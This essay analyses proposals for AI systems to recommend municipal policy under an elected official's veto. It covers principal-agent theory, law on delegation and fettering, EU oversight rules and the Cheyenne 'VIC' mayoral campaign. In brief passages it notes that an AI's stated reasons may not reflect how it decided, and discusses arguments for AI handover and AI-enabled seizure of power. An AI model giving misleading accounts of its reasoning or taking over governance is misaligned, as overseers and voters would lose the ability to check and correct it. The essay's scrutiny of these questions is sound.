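# AI recommendations with a human veto: delegation and accountability in elected government

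## How the arrangement works and where the delegation problem lies

Some candidates and reformers propose that an AI recommend public policy to an elected official, who can refuse its recommendations. The official puts a question to the system, meaning the AI together with its instructions and data. The system returns a recommendation, the official accepts or refuses it, and voters judge the results at the next election.

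A hypothetical town of 40,000 people has received an unexpected $2 million, about $50 per resident. The council has left the spending to the mayor (a real council would probably want a say, but a single decision-maker keeps the example simple). She asks an AI system how to spend the money, and it recommends $1.4 million for storm drains on the low-lying east side and $600,000 for road repairs. She had been leaning towards a sports centre. She can approve or reject the recommendation, and either way she faces the voters in two years.

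An elected official is formally in charge throughout, but whether she is in charge in practice depends on how much she knows about drains and on what happens to the money if she does nothing.

### Two delegations, one ballot

Political scientists often describe elected government as delegation from a principal, who wants something done, to an agent, who does it on the principal's behalf, as Strøm (2000) does in *Delegation and Accountability in Parliamentary Democracies*. Delegation goes wrong when the agent has different aims from the principal and knows more about the job, and the principal lacks the resources to watch the agent closely. Economists distinguish two risks: *adverse selection*, which is picking the wrong agent, and *moral hazard*, which is bad conduct by an agent already in post. Strøm argues that parliamentary government may be well suited to dealing with adverse selection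 but is less certain to curb moral hazard. More detailed instructions only partly help, because nobody can write down in advance what the mayor should do in every case. *Agency Theory*, an overview from Newcastle University, lists such incomplete contracts among the causes of moral hazard.

The town's voters run both risks with their mayor, who may want a sports centre with her name on it. They have long-standing safeguards against that, such as rival candidates and a local newspaper. The arrangement adds a further delegation, from the mayor to the system, in which the voters take no part. They did not vet the system and cannot remove it themselves. If they vote the mayor out, her successor may keep the same software.

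In August 2025, Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, drew some public criticism for using AI in his job. *AI in government?* (Danh, 2025) reports that he told the newspaper Dagens Industri he often asked AI tools for a second opinion, for instance on what others had done. Virginia Dignum, a professor of responsible AI at Umeå University, replied, "We didn't vote for ChatGPT." According to Slashdot's *Swedish PM Under Fire For Using AI In Role*, she also said that AI simply reflects the views of those who built it. That seems too strong, since the question and the data also shape an answer, but her point about the vote does not depend on it.

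Voters do not choose civil servants or consultants either, so an unelected expert adviser is nothing new. Caputo (2025), in *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, draws a parallel with government agencies, which know more about their fields than the legislatures that create them and the courts that oversee them, and which may drift from their original goals. Administrative law exists largely to manage these problems, and Caputo suggests borrowing from it.

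Delegating to an AI only partly resembles delegating to a human agent. In *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025) examine how well the standard assumptions of principal-agent theory hold when the agent is an AI. An AI has no self-interested intentions that would lead it to shirk, as a human agent might, but its output can depart from the principal's goals for technical reasons such as biased training data, a badly specified model or a vague objective. Human agents are hard to observe, and many AI systems are harder still, even for administrators with technical training. The theory also assumes that the principal sets the terms, but governments often have to take what a supplier offers, and taking the work back is expensive once the staff who used to do it have gone.

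The system has no re-election campaign to run and no relatives who could profit from town contracts, which is surely a large part of its appeal. But the town can't influence it through pay, promotion or the threat of dismissal, as it could a human adviser. It might be able to put similar pressure on the supplier, but with 40,000 people it is probably too small a customer for the supplier to care.

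### Who answers for the drains

*Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007) gives *accountability*, a term used loosely in politics, a narrow meaning that someone can check. It is a relationship between an actor and a forum, which is whoever the actor must answer to. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Bovens insists on the possibility of consequences because without it the actor is only supplying information.

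The mayor and the system fit poorly into the roles of forum and actor in Bovens's account of accountability. She can question the system, and Bovens does count a veto among the consequences that a forum may impose. But the system is under no obligation in any sense that matters, and it loses nothing when she refuses a recommendation. If she asks why it preferred drains, it will produce reasons, but they need not describe how it reached that recommendation.

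Political accountability, as Bovens describes it, runs back up the chain of delegation. Civil servants answer to ministers, ministers to parliament, and representatives, in some sense, to voters. Everyone in the middle is an agent of those above and a principal to those below. In the town, the last link in the chain is an AI system, which cannot be held to account, so accountability has to start with the mayor. Otherwise, the town has what Bovens calls the problem of many hands, in which the mayor blames the system, the supplier blames the data, and an outsider cannot work out who contributed what.

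A human veto is separate from accountability to voters. The veto gives the mayor control over a recommendation before it takes effect. Bovens treats control as the broader notion, covering any means of directing conduct, while accountability requires someone to justify past conduct to a forum. A mayor could veto every third recommendation without explaining her decisions to anyone. Publishing the recommendations would provide material for scrutiny, but a particular forum would still have to examine it.

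### General policy and individual cases

Much of the research on AI in government concerns decisions about individuals, such as whether someone gets a benefit or bail. The subject here is general policy, such as a budget, a zoning rule or a bus timetable. Someone whose benefit claim fails can cite an existing rule and appeal. A west-side resident who would have liked the sports centre usually has no entitlement to cite and no tribunal to go to, so accountability for general policy depends almost entirely on politics.

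It also limits what we can conclude from the evidence. Wuttke and colleagues ran a survey experiment with 1,198 people in the United Kingdom, who read short descriptions of tax administration, welfare approval and bail assessment, done either by humans or with AI. A description that stressed the benefits of AI raised average trust in government from 3.21 to 3.71, but also raised the feeling of losing control by 0.36 points on a seven-point scale. Respondents who also read a warning that the state would come to depend on AI reported an average sense of lost control of 5.43, compared with 4.14 among those who read about human officials. The shares above the middle of the scale were 81.6% and 45.4%.

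Some of that jump is unsurprising, because the warnings explicitly described a danger. The smaller result is more telling, because respondents felt less in control even when the text described only benefits. The experiment did not test whether this feeling is stronger when the question is which goals a town should pursue, though it might be.

### Deciding and merely signing

The mayor has the legal power to decide, but she may not control the decision in practice. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes *formal authority*, the right to decide, from *real authority*, effective control over what is decided. A boss can always overrule a subordinate, but she will refrain if the subordinate knows much more than she does and their aims are not too far apart, because she might choose something worse. The subordinate then has real authority without formal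 authority.

Their model puts this in one line. Let *E* be the probability that the principal finds out which project is best for her, and *e* the probability that the agent finds out which project it prefers. Her best project is worth *B* to her. The agent's favourite is worth, on average, a fraction *α* of that, so *α* measures how well their aims match. Studying the question costs her *g*(*E*). If she keeps formal authority, her expected payoff is

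*EB* + (1 − *E*)*eαB* − *g*(*E*).

When she is informed, she picks her own best project. When she is not, and the agent has something to propose, she rubber-stamps it.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the mayor finds the answer to one question in five (*E* = 0.2) and the system finds it nine times in ten (*e* = 0.9). Of 100 such questions, she settles 20 on her own judgement and 72 by following the system's recommendation, although she has full formal authority over all of them. In the remaining eight, neither finds an answer and the money stays unspent.

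The model also predicts how much the mayor will check. Becoming informed gains her (1 − *αe*)*B*. With *α* at 0.7, that is 37% of the value of the best project. If the system improves until *α* and *e* are both 0.95, the gain falls below 10%. So a mayor who uses her time sensibly will check less as the system gets better. She need not be lazy or subject to *automation bias* (the tendency to accept a machine's output when other available evidence shows it is wrong). However, outsiders cannot tell from her signature whether she studied the recommendation for a week or only glanced at it.

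The first of two reasons to be careful in applying this to elected government is that *α* measures the match between the system and the mayor, which may differ from its match with the voters. If the system suits her very well but suits them badly, she has little reason to examine its recommendations closely, and nobody else can veto them. The veto therefore protects the voters' aims only as far as the official shares them.

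The other is that the model makes signing blind fairly safe. It assumes that an agent who has learned nothing would rather admit it than name a project at random, since a bad project would hurt the agent too. It also assumes that the agent's favourite project is never worse for the principal than doing nothing. An AI system has nothing to lose from a failed drainage scheme, and it may well give a confident answer with little evidence. Aghion and Tirole also consider a variant in which one of the candidate projects would harm the principal. An uninformed principal can then still use her formal authority by withholding approval until the agent supplies verifiable information that rules out the harmful project. This variant seems a better model for a mayor who is not an engineer. She cannot tell which plan is best, but she can refuse to sign until she has flood records that a third party can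 check.

### Four forms, by who must act

Proposals that all promise "AI advice with a human in charge" can differ in what has to happen before a recommendation takes effect.

| Form | The recommendation takes effect when | If the official does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Advice on request | the official writes a decision of her own that uses it | existing policy stays |
| Approval | the official signs it | existing policy stays |
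| Default adoption | a deadline passes without a veto | it takes effect |
| Promise to follow | the official enacts it, as she told voters she always would | existing policy usually stays, and she has broken her word |

Kristersson described *advice on request*. The mayor reads the advice about the drains and then decides whether to spend the money on the sports centre, the drains, or half on each. She need not tell anyone that she asked unless a rule requires it. She keeps all her formal authority, but how much real authority has moved to the system depends on how much she knew before she asked.

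Suppose the town now passes a rule that makes the system's plan the official proposal and requires her *approval*. She can sign it or veto it, and a veto leaves existing policy in place, so the $2 million stays in the reserve. To fund the sports centre, she would need the power to amend the plan, which the rule may not give her. Without that power, she will sign if she thinks the drains are a mediocre idea but better than leaving the money unspent. How useful a veto is without the power to amend therefore depends on how bad the status quo is, and political scientists have worked out this relation in a formal model.

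Under *default adoption*, the same plan goes ahead after 30 days unless she stops it. Aghion and Tirole analyse a similar arrangement, contingent delegation, in which the agent starts work without prior approval and the principal may halt it afterwards at a cost. The principal then intervenes only when the loss from letting the work continue exceeds that cost. If cancelling the contracts and dealing with the resulting dispute would cost her the equivalent of $300,000, she will let a plan stand even if she knows it is $200,000 worse than her own choice. Stopping the plan before the deadline costs less, but she still has to notice it, study it and draft a refusal in time. Aghion and Tirole remark that company directors who wait for the annual report before getting involved usually have to rubber-stamp it. If she lets the 30 days pass, she may also leave no reasons for voters to examine.

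A *promise to follow* the system need not change the law. Victor Miller offered voters roughly this when he ran for mayor of Cheyenne, Wyoming, in 2024. The mayor's signature is still necessary, but the promise changes her mandate, meaning what voters authorised when they elected her. If she comes to think the drains are a mistake, she can break her promise or sign against her own judgement. Suppose she signs, the east side floods anyway, and a resident asks why she chose that plan. She can truthfully answer that she had promised to follow the system, but that doesn't justify the drains.

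In Aghion and Tirole's model, the main gain from giving up formal authority is that a subordinate puts in more effort when nobody can overrule him. An AI system does not put in less effort when a mayor overrules it, though its supplier conceivably might. The case for the last two forms, which bind the mayor, therefore has to rest on something else, perhaps speed or the wish to keep her pet projects out of the budget. Speed is a fair reason where delay does harm. The wish to restrain her is hard to reconcile with the veto, since voters who do not trust her judgement about a sports centre would still be relying on it to catch the system's mistakes.

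## Choosing which decisions to hand over, and on what terms

A town that wants a lasting arrangement must decide in advance which kinds of decision to hand to the system, and which of the four forms, from advice on request to a promise to follow its recommendations, suits each kind. The answers should probably differ for road repairs and school closures.

### Four tests

A decision handed to an AI system should have an aim that residents broadly share. A system can look for the cheapest way to stop the east side flooding, but whether dry basements matter more than a sports centre depends on what residents value. In *Smart Support for Councillors*, Clark (2025) argues that no algorithm can make a genuine value judgement, and gives the example of a community choosing between a new library and better storm drains. A system will still answer such a question if the mayor asks it, and its answer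 will put one aim above another without any voter having made that choice.

A decision the mayor hands over should have measurable results, preferably before the next election, because voters who cannot tell whether a policy worked have little to judge her on. The town should also be able to reverse the decision with tolerable expense and disruption, since some recommendations will be wrong and nobody will notice until later. And the mayor should be able to check the AI's recommendation, either herself or through someone who does not work for the supplier, so that she knows when to use her veto.

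| | Road repair | Bus subsidy | School closure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed aims | mostly | only after someone sets them | no |
| Measurable results | yes, within a year or two | yes for passengers, less so for access to work | slowly and in part |
| Reversible | yes, for the price of a repair | mostly, after a trial year | hardly, once the town sells the building |
| Checkable | yes, by inspecting a sample | partly | the forecasts, but not the final balance |
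| Suitable form | approval, or default adoption for small jobs | approval, with power to amend | advice on request |

Road repair is a good candidate for delegation partly because it consists of many small decisions, which can be checked by sampling. Suppose the system ranks 200 stretches of road and the mayor sends an engineer to inspect ten at random. If a quarter of the rankings are badly wrong, the chance that the engineer finds at least one mistake is about 1 − 0.75¹⁰, or 94%. But people may agree less about the aims of road repair than it seems. The town could fix the worst roads first or the busiest ones. A system that relies on complaints will also favour streets whose residents complain, so the engineer should compare the rankings across neighbourhoods as well.

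Someone has to choose the aim of the bus subsidy first. In an invented example, $240,000 a year buys either 80,000 trips on a busy route, at $3 each, or 20,000 trips from an outlying estate where many people have no car, at $12 each. A system told to maximise passengers will pick the busy route, but passenger data can't show that it should. If the council first guarantees every estate an hourly bus, the system can reasonably draw up the timetable. The subsidy could then lapse after a year unless the council renews it.

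The decision to close a school fails most of the tests. Closure saves money, but parents also care about the journey to school and the effect on the neighbourhood. The effects take years to appear, and nobody sees what would have happened had the school stayed open. The system can still forecast enrolment, and a statistician can check its method against past years. Those forecasts are useful advice, but the town should not make the system's plan the official proposal, because the mayor might then have to choose between that plan and no change at all.

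The decisions that pass these tests are largely the ones where AI adds least. An engineer with a spreadsheet can rank roads, so the gain there is mostly time. Good advice would be worth more on a school closure, but bad advice would also be harder to notice and to undo. Better systems would improve the forecasts, but residents could still disagree about the closure, and a closed school would still be hard to reopen.

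Clark treats several weaknesses of AI as permanent, including its lack of moral agency and its inability to go beyond patterns in its training data. The claim about patterns looks the most doubtful, because one can test how well a system copes with a new situation, and the result may change.

### Help with the reading

Clark's main proposal leaves every decision with elected officials. He wrote it for the New Zealand Initiative, a think tank supported by chief executives of major New Zealand businesses. A councillor in a large city may have to read 500 to 1,000 pages for each round of meetings, often in two or three days. Full-time staff write those pages, choose which options to evaluate and keep their jobs after elections. Councillors therefore often accept staff recommendations without much scrutiny, which gives the staff what Aghion and Tirole call real authority. A researcher for every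 councillor would cost too much for most councils, and Clark thinks AI tools could do some of that work.

He illustrates this with an imaginary councillor who asks an AI assistant about a real 68-page paper on Wellington's transport plan. She requests a summary, the plan's weaknesses, questions to raise, and an economist's view. The assistant points out that the paper lacks detailed cost estimates and binding milestones and relies heavily on cooperation from central government. These are sensible points to raise, but the example shows only what a tool can produce. It does not measure how many of the criticisms were mistaken, or whether a councillor who read them would vote better.

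The best objection is that councillors may come to depend on software instead of staff. Clark sees this risk and wants them to learn the basics of the job first. He also warns that a tool may favour material produced by the council, which would defeat its purpose. Training councillors won't help much with that, because the town's own staff probably wrote most of the available material on local matters such as drains.

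Giving city staff more freedom to use their judgement usually makes their decisions harder to audit. In *AI and the Transformation of Accountability and Discretion in Urban Governance*, Goldsmith and Yang (2025) hope that AI can ease this trade-off by giving staff better information and keeping a record for supervisors to review. They call this *accountable discretion*. In an interview with Harvard Kennedy School, Goldsmith gives the example of a traffic engineer who adjusts a walk signal after checking crash data and pedestrian counts, without waiting months for a change in procedure.

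Goldsmith and Yang's evidence is suggestive at best. In Spain's Valencia region, a system called SALER flags possible irregularities in public purchasing, and civil servants decide what to do about each alert. In Swiss employment services, however, AI scores of employability nudged caseworkers towards easier clients at the expense of those in greater need. Goldsmith and Yang's argument is conceptual, and nobody has yet used data to test their diagram of discretion and accountability rising together.

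The harder problem is that the mayor, unlike the engineer, has no supervisor. A town that borrows the idea should therefore name someone to read the log of her decisions, perhaps a council audit committee with the right to call her in.

### Rules for supervising an expert

A mayor who cannot judge a drainage plan is in much the same position as a court reviewing an expert agency. Caputo explains how American administrative law deals with this problem. Congress must give an agency an "intelligible principle" to guide its work, and it must be especially explicit about what it is delegating on major questions. Courts check whether the agency considered the evidence and gave its true reasons at the time, even when they cannot tell whether the decision was right. Before making a rule, the agency must usually publish its proposal and invite comments.

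Caputo applies this to AI governance. A system might, for instance, work out when a new model needs a full safety evaluation, and an accountable human would accept or reject the proposed threshold. Extending this to town policy is an analogy, but a fairly natural one. The council would write down the aim and limits of the task, exclude some subjects, and require the system to address residents' comments before the mayor decides. Those comments can also improve the recommendations, since people on the east side know which streets flood.

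The duty to give reasons is the weak point, because it assumes that the stated reasons explain the decision. Caputo hopes that researchers will eventually be surer of an AI's reasons than anyone can be of a human agency's, by monitoring the reasoning a model writes out or studying its internal workings. Goldsmith and Yang are less hopeful, and cite 2025 research suggesting that models remain opaque even when they appear to show their reasoning. For now, it seems safer to place the duty on the mayor, who can check the claims in the system's explanation and then sign her own reasons.

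### A proxy for every citizen

Other reformers would give each resident a personal AI. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Be Your Personal Political Proxy* (2025), an extract from the book *Rewiring Democracy*, begins with the problem that voters can tell their representatives little, since an election offers only a few choices and most ballot measures allow only yes or no. A personal proxy would learn its owner's views, ask when it was unsure, and advise on how to vote. More speculatively, it could vote on its owner's behalf, or join millions of other proxies in debating and passing laws.

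A proxy can misread its owner, favour its manufacturer's views or be hacked. AI Frontiers suggests that a proxy could guess its owner's answers to new questions and ask whether it was right, which would give an error rate for each person's proxy. A proxy that is right 95% of the time and votes on 300 items a year will cast about 15 votes its owner would have opposed, and the owner won't know which. Across a town, unrelated mistakes would partly cancel out, but a slight bias shared by every proxy from the same supplier would not, and it could decide a close vote.

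AI Frontiers also raises the deeper objection that people form political preferences by arguing with one another. A west-side resident might give up the sports centre after hearing a neighbour describe a flooded basement, but a proxy trained on last year's opinions would still vote for the centre. Lechterman makes the same objection in *The Perfect Politician* to a similar scheme by the physicist César Hidalgo. A central question is therefore whether citizens bring finished preferences to politics or work them out there. If they mostly work them out there, proxies are better suited to showing the mayor what residents currently think than to voting on their behalf.

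Proxies would also spread the job of checking across thousands of people. Each resident could override their own proxy but would have even less reason than the mayor to study a drainage plan, because a single vote rarely changes the result.

### If the system governed better

Some people would go further and replace politicians. Lechterman cites a 2021 survey by IE University in which 51% of Europeans supported replacing at least some politicians with AI, as did 40% of Americans, 31% of Britons and more than 75% of Chinese respondents. Supporting the idea in the abstract is easier than accepting a particular system's decision to close the local school, so the results are clearer evidence of dissatisfaction with politicians than of consent to anything specific.

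Handing political decisions to an AI is attractive because it does not get tired, is hard to bribe and can process whole libraries. Lechterman's practical objection is that elected office involves far more than answering questions and casting votes. Politicians also negotiate, manage staff and meet people who want incompatible things, and he doubts that a chatbot could do this without human supervision. Much of this objection does not apply to an elected human who uses an AI, because she still does those parts of the job.

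Lechterman then imagines an "algocrat", a system that governs by its own judgement of justice and the common good, and does it better than people can. He argues that someone who values democracy only for its results would have a moral obligation to hand over power. Others value democracy because unequal power marks some people as superior. Lechterman doubts that this concern is a reason to keep democracy, since the algocrat is not a person who lives among us and enjoys privileges. He seems to dismiss the concern too quickly, because the people who built and maintained the algocrat would live among us.

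Lechterman does not rebut the objection from alienation, which is that even good laws might not feel like our own if they did not come from our own agency. He is unsure how much this matters compared with a large reduction in injustice. Still, the objection gives the town a reason to let the mayor amend plans as well as veto them, so that the residents' representative helps write them.

Scott Alexander's *Against Against Handover*, published on Astral Codex Ten, defends giving governance to AI altogether. He argues that humans should put their own interests first, and he rejects the view that AIs should take over at humanity's expense, but he thinks aligned AIs in control might serve human interests well. He sees the state as largely a service provider, so if machines can legislate better than people, he considers automating legislation no stranger than automating refuse collection. In one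 of his scenarios, a constitutional amendment allows a future version of Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to run for president. It cannot lie, has no wants of its own and outperforms every human candidate, and Alexander asks whether readers would vote for it.

A reader who accepts all of that can object to little except alienation. But the example assumes that the system is as good as it appears, which is what a real electorate would most need to find out. The comparison with refuse collection also assumes that people agree on the aim. Nearly everyone wants the bins emptied, but money spent on the library can't be spent on the drains, and people may disagree about which matters more.

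Alexander's more troubling argument is that AI could let whoever commands it seize power permanently. Tyrants currently need workers and soldiers, who can refuse to cooperate, but AI might replace both. He would therefore rather have military AIs loyal to democracy than to any person. If he is right, a president's veto over such systems could itself be dangerous. The argument applies much less to a mayor with $2 million to spend and courts above her.

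### Powers an official cannot give away

English law already limits delegation, because a person to whom Parliament has given a power must normally exercise it personally. In *Carltona v Commissioners of Works* (1943), the Court of Appeal upheld a civil servant's wartime order, made in the minister's name, to requisition a factory. Lord Greene reasoned that ministers have too many functions to perform them all in person, so their officials' decisions count in law as the ministers' own. In return, the minister answers to Parliament, including for choosing an official too junior for the task.

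The reasoning in *Carltona* fits software poorly, because software is not an official through whom the minister's department acts. The case is also mainly about ministers. Section 101 of the Local Government Act 1972 allows English councils to delegate to a committee, a subcommittee, an officer or another council, and an AI system is none of these.

Officials may lawfully take advice, but the legality of a decision can depend on whether they made it themselves. In *Lavender v Minister of Housing and Local Government* (1970), the housing minister refused permission to dig gravel on farmland because his policy was to refuse whenever the agriculture minister objected. The court quashed the refusal because he had in effect let his colleague decide. A mayor who approves whatever the system recommends could face a similar challenge, even though she signs every document.

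A promise to follow the system may conflict with the related rule against *fettering*, which means binding oneself in advance. In *British Oxygen v Minister of Technology* (1971), a company wanted investment grants for large numbers of gas cylinders it had bought at about £20 each, but the ministry's policy was to pay nothing for items under £25. The House of Lords found for the ministry, holding that a public body may adopt a policy, even a precise one, if it stays willing to listen to anyone with something new to say.

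That case began with one company's application, but the same idea also applies to general policy. In *Bromley v Greater London Council* (1981), the House of Lords struck down a 25% cut in London's public transport fares, mainly because of the wording of the transport statute and the council's duty to its ratepayers. Some of the judges also criticised the majority party for treating its manifesto promise as binding. An English mayor could therefore probably promise to give the system's advice great weight and to consider objections each time, but a promise always to follow the advice would invite a lawsuit.

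American law has a separate doctrine on delegation to private bodies, which matters when a company supplies the AI system. In *Carter v Carter Coal* (1936), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let large coal producers and miners agree on terms that bound the rest of the industry. The Court objected especially to giving power to private parties whose interests might conflict with those of the people they regulated. In *Sunshine Anthracite Coal v Adkins* (1940), it upheld a revised scheme in which private boards proposed prices and a public commission could approve, reject or change them.

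The Court reasoned similarly in *FCC v Consumers' Research* (2025), which concerned a private company that helps run a federal telecommunications fund. The Court allowed the company to project how much money the fund will need because the company remains subordinate to the Federal Communications Commission. Under the commission's rules, the projections count as approved if the commission takes no action within 14 days, so default adoption is not automatically unconstitutional. But the commission could revise the figures, and forecasting a fund's costs is a much narrower task than choosing between drains and a sports centre.

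A town would also have to check state law, which can be stricter. In 1997 the Texas Supreme Court struck down a delegation to a private foundation set up to eradicate boll weevils, a cotton pest. The court considered, among other things, whether a public body could meaningfully review the foundation's actions and whether the foundation had a financial interest in them. The second factor would be a problem for an AI supplier that also sells flood sensors, because it could profit from its system's recommendations.

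### European rules on human oversight

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, stay alert to automation bias, interpret their output, and disregard, override or stop them. Article 26 requires organisations using these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

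These high-risk duties were due to apply in August 2026, but an amending law that took effect on 27 July postponed them, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the Act's list of sensitive uses, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into products that already have their own safety rules.

The list includes systems that assess eligibility for public benefits or assign pupils to schools, but not systems that advise on a town budget or a bus timetable. Article 14 would therefore usually not cover a system that recommends closing a school, but it would cover one that assigns the displaced children to other schools.

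Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, instead applies to decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. People have a right not to be subject to such decisions, with exceptions for certain contracts, explicit consent and decisions that legislation authorises with suitable safeguards.

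The EU Court of Justice's *SCHUFA* ruling of December 2023 made it harder for an organisation to escape Article 22 by having an employee approve each result. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculated scores that lenders used when deciding on loans, and a low score led to refusal in almost every case. The court in effect looked at who had real authority, not just formal authority, and held that producing the score can itself be an automated decision when a lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the agency could say it only supplied a number, and the lender could say a human had made the decision.

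| Rule | General policy | Individual decisions |
|---|---|---|
| English limits on delegating or fettering a power | yes | yes |
| US limits on delegation to private bodies | yes | yes, alongside rights to a fair procedure |
| AI Act, Article 14 | only if the use is on the high-risk list, which omits ordinary budgeting | yes, for listed uses |
| GDPR, Article 22, and *SCHUFA* | no, unless the policy amounts to a decision about identifiable people | yes, if automation effectively decides and the effect is significant |

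The most detailed rules on human oversight mostly don't cover the kind of policy a mayor would ask about, which older public law covers in more general terms. A town could copy Article 14's requirements into its own rules, but it would need to adapt them because they mainly address risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. Building a mediocre sports centre, for example, poses none of those risks.

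### What two American towns require

Cottage City, Maryland, has considered an ordinance that would apply to general policy. The *Model Municipal Ordinance* covers any AI system whose recommendations influence municipal operations or decisions. Employees responsible for those decisions must review the output, exercise independent judgement and keep the authority to override it. No output may count as a final decision without human evaluation. This last rule appears to forbid default adoption, since a plan that takes effect without anyone reviewing it has had no human evaluation.

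The draft has gaps in how it covers elected officials. It assigns review duties to "municipal employees", and it is unclear whether that includes a mayor. Residents can request a review of a decision that affects them, which works better for a refused permit than for a budget. The public record would describe each system and its purpose but would not list its recommendations.

Oddly, the text also allows the governing body to authorise any prohibited use through a public process, even the use of systems known to discriminate. State and federal law would presumably still forbid those systems, but a town copying the text should remove the exception.

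An agenda from the Town of Cottage City (2026) lists the text as a proposed ordinance for discussion, while marking some other items for a vote. The text should therefore count as a proposal unless later minutes show that the commission adopted it.

South Bend, Indiana, has AI rules in force, according to its mayor, James Mueller. In a statement reported in WVPE's *Critchlow adopts AI policy for mayoral campaign*, he said that a person is accountable for the work and that staff double-check outputs. New tools need an internal audit and formal approval before the city buys them. His campaign dates the policy to spring 2025, but Mueller spoke of rules set more than two years ago, so there may have been an earlier version.

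His challenger, Jason Critchlow, plans to unveil a proposed AI ordinance in January 2027. An ordinance would normally bind a future mayor more firmly than an administrative policy, which the mayor's own administration can often rewrite.

South Bend requires approval before a system is purchased, while Cottage City's draft leaves the choice of system mostly to its general duties of review. As Mueller summarizes South Bend's rules, though, double-checking might mean only correcting facts and figures. Cottage City's wording is better suited to policy recommendations, because a drainage plan can have every figure right and still put the money in the wrong place. Neither set of rules can guarantee that the reviewer will disagree when she should, because that depends on her time, knowledge and incentives.

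## Putting the arrangement to voters: the candidates who promised to follow an AI

Several candidates have asked voters to approve this kind of arrangement. Some promised to do whatever an AI recommended, while others promised to vote as residents directed, using an AI to collect and sort residents' views. In every such campaign that reached a ballot, the legal candidate was a human. The most fully documented campaign is Victor Miller's 2024 run for mayor of Cheyenne, Wyoming.

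### From a records request to a campaign

Miller, who worked at the county library, anonymously asked the city in spring 2024 for the job descriptions of a category of law enforcement officers, and the city refused. Wolfson (2024) reports in *Meet VIC, Wyoming’s First AI Candidate Running For Cheyenne Mayor* that the city attorney told Miller he could not file a request anonymously. But the state ombudsman agreed with Miller that no Wyoming law prohibited anonymous requests. The city eventually gave him the records as an exception but would not commit to changing its practice.

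Miller thought an AI would not have made that mistake and began to wonder whether one would make a better mayor than any human. Rosenzweig-Ziff and Sampson (2024) report in *Mayoral candidate vows to let VIC, an AI bot, run Wyoming's capital* that he built a custom chatbot on ChatGPT, gave it the city's ordinances, and filled in a $25 application to run for mayor. He wrote "VIC" on the line for his ballot name. Then he went home and asked the chatbot what the letters should stand for, and it produced "Virtual Integrated Citizen".

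The records dispute was about a legal question with a fairly clear answer, and software that can search the statutes may well handle such questions better than a busy city office. Many of a mayor's decisions have no such answer. In Wyoming Public Media's *Wyoming man seeks to make artificial intelligence the mayor of Cheyenne*, a reporter asked how VIC would decide whether to accept federal money for a passenger train to Fort Collins. Miller suggested that an AI in office might use "human input" to reflect the city's political leanings, but he did not explain whose input it would be. He still hoped to see where the data alone would lead.

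Miller planned to give VIC the supporting documents for each decision, which came to 422 pages for one council meeting he attended. VIC would return a vote with an explanation, and Miller would cast that vote. In practice, the chatbot would also hold the mayor's power to sign or veto the council's legislation. Miller would shake hands and attend ribbon-cuttings. He called himself VIC's "meat avatar", meaning the human body that the law required.

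Miller still had to tell VIC what to aim for. According to Powell Tribune's *Can voters elect an AI for mayor*, his $20-a-month subscription limited him to 8,000 characters of supporting material. He told the chatbot to have a sense of humour, to be sceptical of lofty proposals and never to change its votes. The last instruction is a substantive choice about how to govern, since a council may learn something new between meetings. Miller nevertheless told Wolfson that he would have no more influence over VIC than any other resident.

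Miller also presented VIC as free of bias, and said he had tried to introduce biases to check that the model could resist them. The test was informal, and he was the person with the strongest interest in VIC passing it. When Thier asked about VIC's politics after the election for *The rise and fall of America's AI mayoral candidate* (2024), Miller replied that the literature on such models tended to find them slightly left-leaning, and he called VIC pragmatic and centrist. That may be an acceptable outlook for a mayor, but voters could reasonably have wanted to hear about it before they voted.

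### Whose candidacy it was

On 10 June 2024, Wyoming's secretary of state, Chuck Gray, wrote to the Cheyenne city clerk, Kristina Jones, to object. State law required a candidate to be a "qualified elector", and he argued that only a real person could be one. Jones replied two days later that she disagreed. Miller was the person who had applied, she wrote, and he remained the candidate even if he had decided to take direction from a chatbot.

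The two officials, Gray and Jones, disagreed over whether Miller's statements to the press had turned his application into somebody else's. National coverage made this look like a dispute over whether an AI could run for office. But Gray acknowledged in his letter that Miller himself was a qualified elector, according to Cowboy State Daily's *Chuck Gray Wants To Shut Down Wyoming’s First AI Candidate* (2024), and Jones never claimed that a bot could run, as Lange (2024) pointed out in *Wyoming Voters Deserve Better Than The Circus In Cheyenne*. I think Jones had the better argument, and many election lawyers might agree, because a clerk who could reject candidates over whose advice they planned to take would have great power over elections.

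On 5 July, county clerk Debra Lee announced in *Statement on Laramie County ballot and Cheyenne mayoral candidate Victor Miller* (Lee, 2024) that Miller would appear on the ballot under his own name and that no AI was running for office in the county. She gave two reasons for refusing to list him as "VIC". Wyoming law may allow a candidate to use the name by which he is generally known, but Miller was not generally known as VIC. He had also told interviewers many times that he and VIC were separate, so printing the chatbot's name would confuse voters.

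County lawyer Brad Lund explained the reasoning further in *AI Candidate Can Run For Cheyenne Mayor, But Won't Be On Ballot* (Wolfson, 2024). He said the county regarded Miller as the person people would be voting for and never considered throwing out the campaign. Its only major concern was that human beings should run the government. But the ruling ensured only that the officeholder would be human. Miller was still free to promise to do whatever VIC recommended, and he repeated that promise the same day.

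### Partner or conduit

Voters who followed the campaign closely would have found two incompatible accounts of what Miller would do in office. In the first, he and VIC would work together. VIC's answers to the press recommended a "hybrid" of AI and human leadership. Digital Trends' *Wyoming mayoral candidate wants AI to run his administration* quotes text VIC generated for reporters, which described a blend of AI capabilities with human judgement. In an interview for Denver7's *Man vying for Cheyenne mayoral seat wants to be humble meat avatar*, the chatbot also proposed a community committee to review its decisions.

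Miller rejected this account. He told Wolfson that VIC was "humble bragging" and would make all the decisions, and he promised to let it do "100% of the voting". He would still have held a legal veto over VIC's recommendations, since nobody else could sign for the mayor, but he was promising never to use it.

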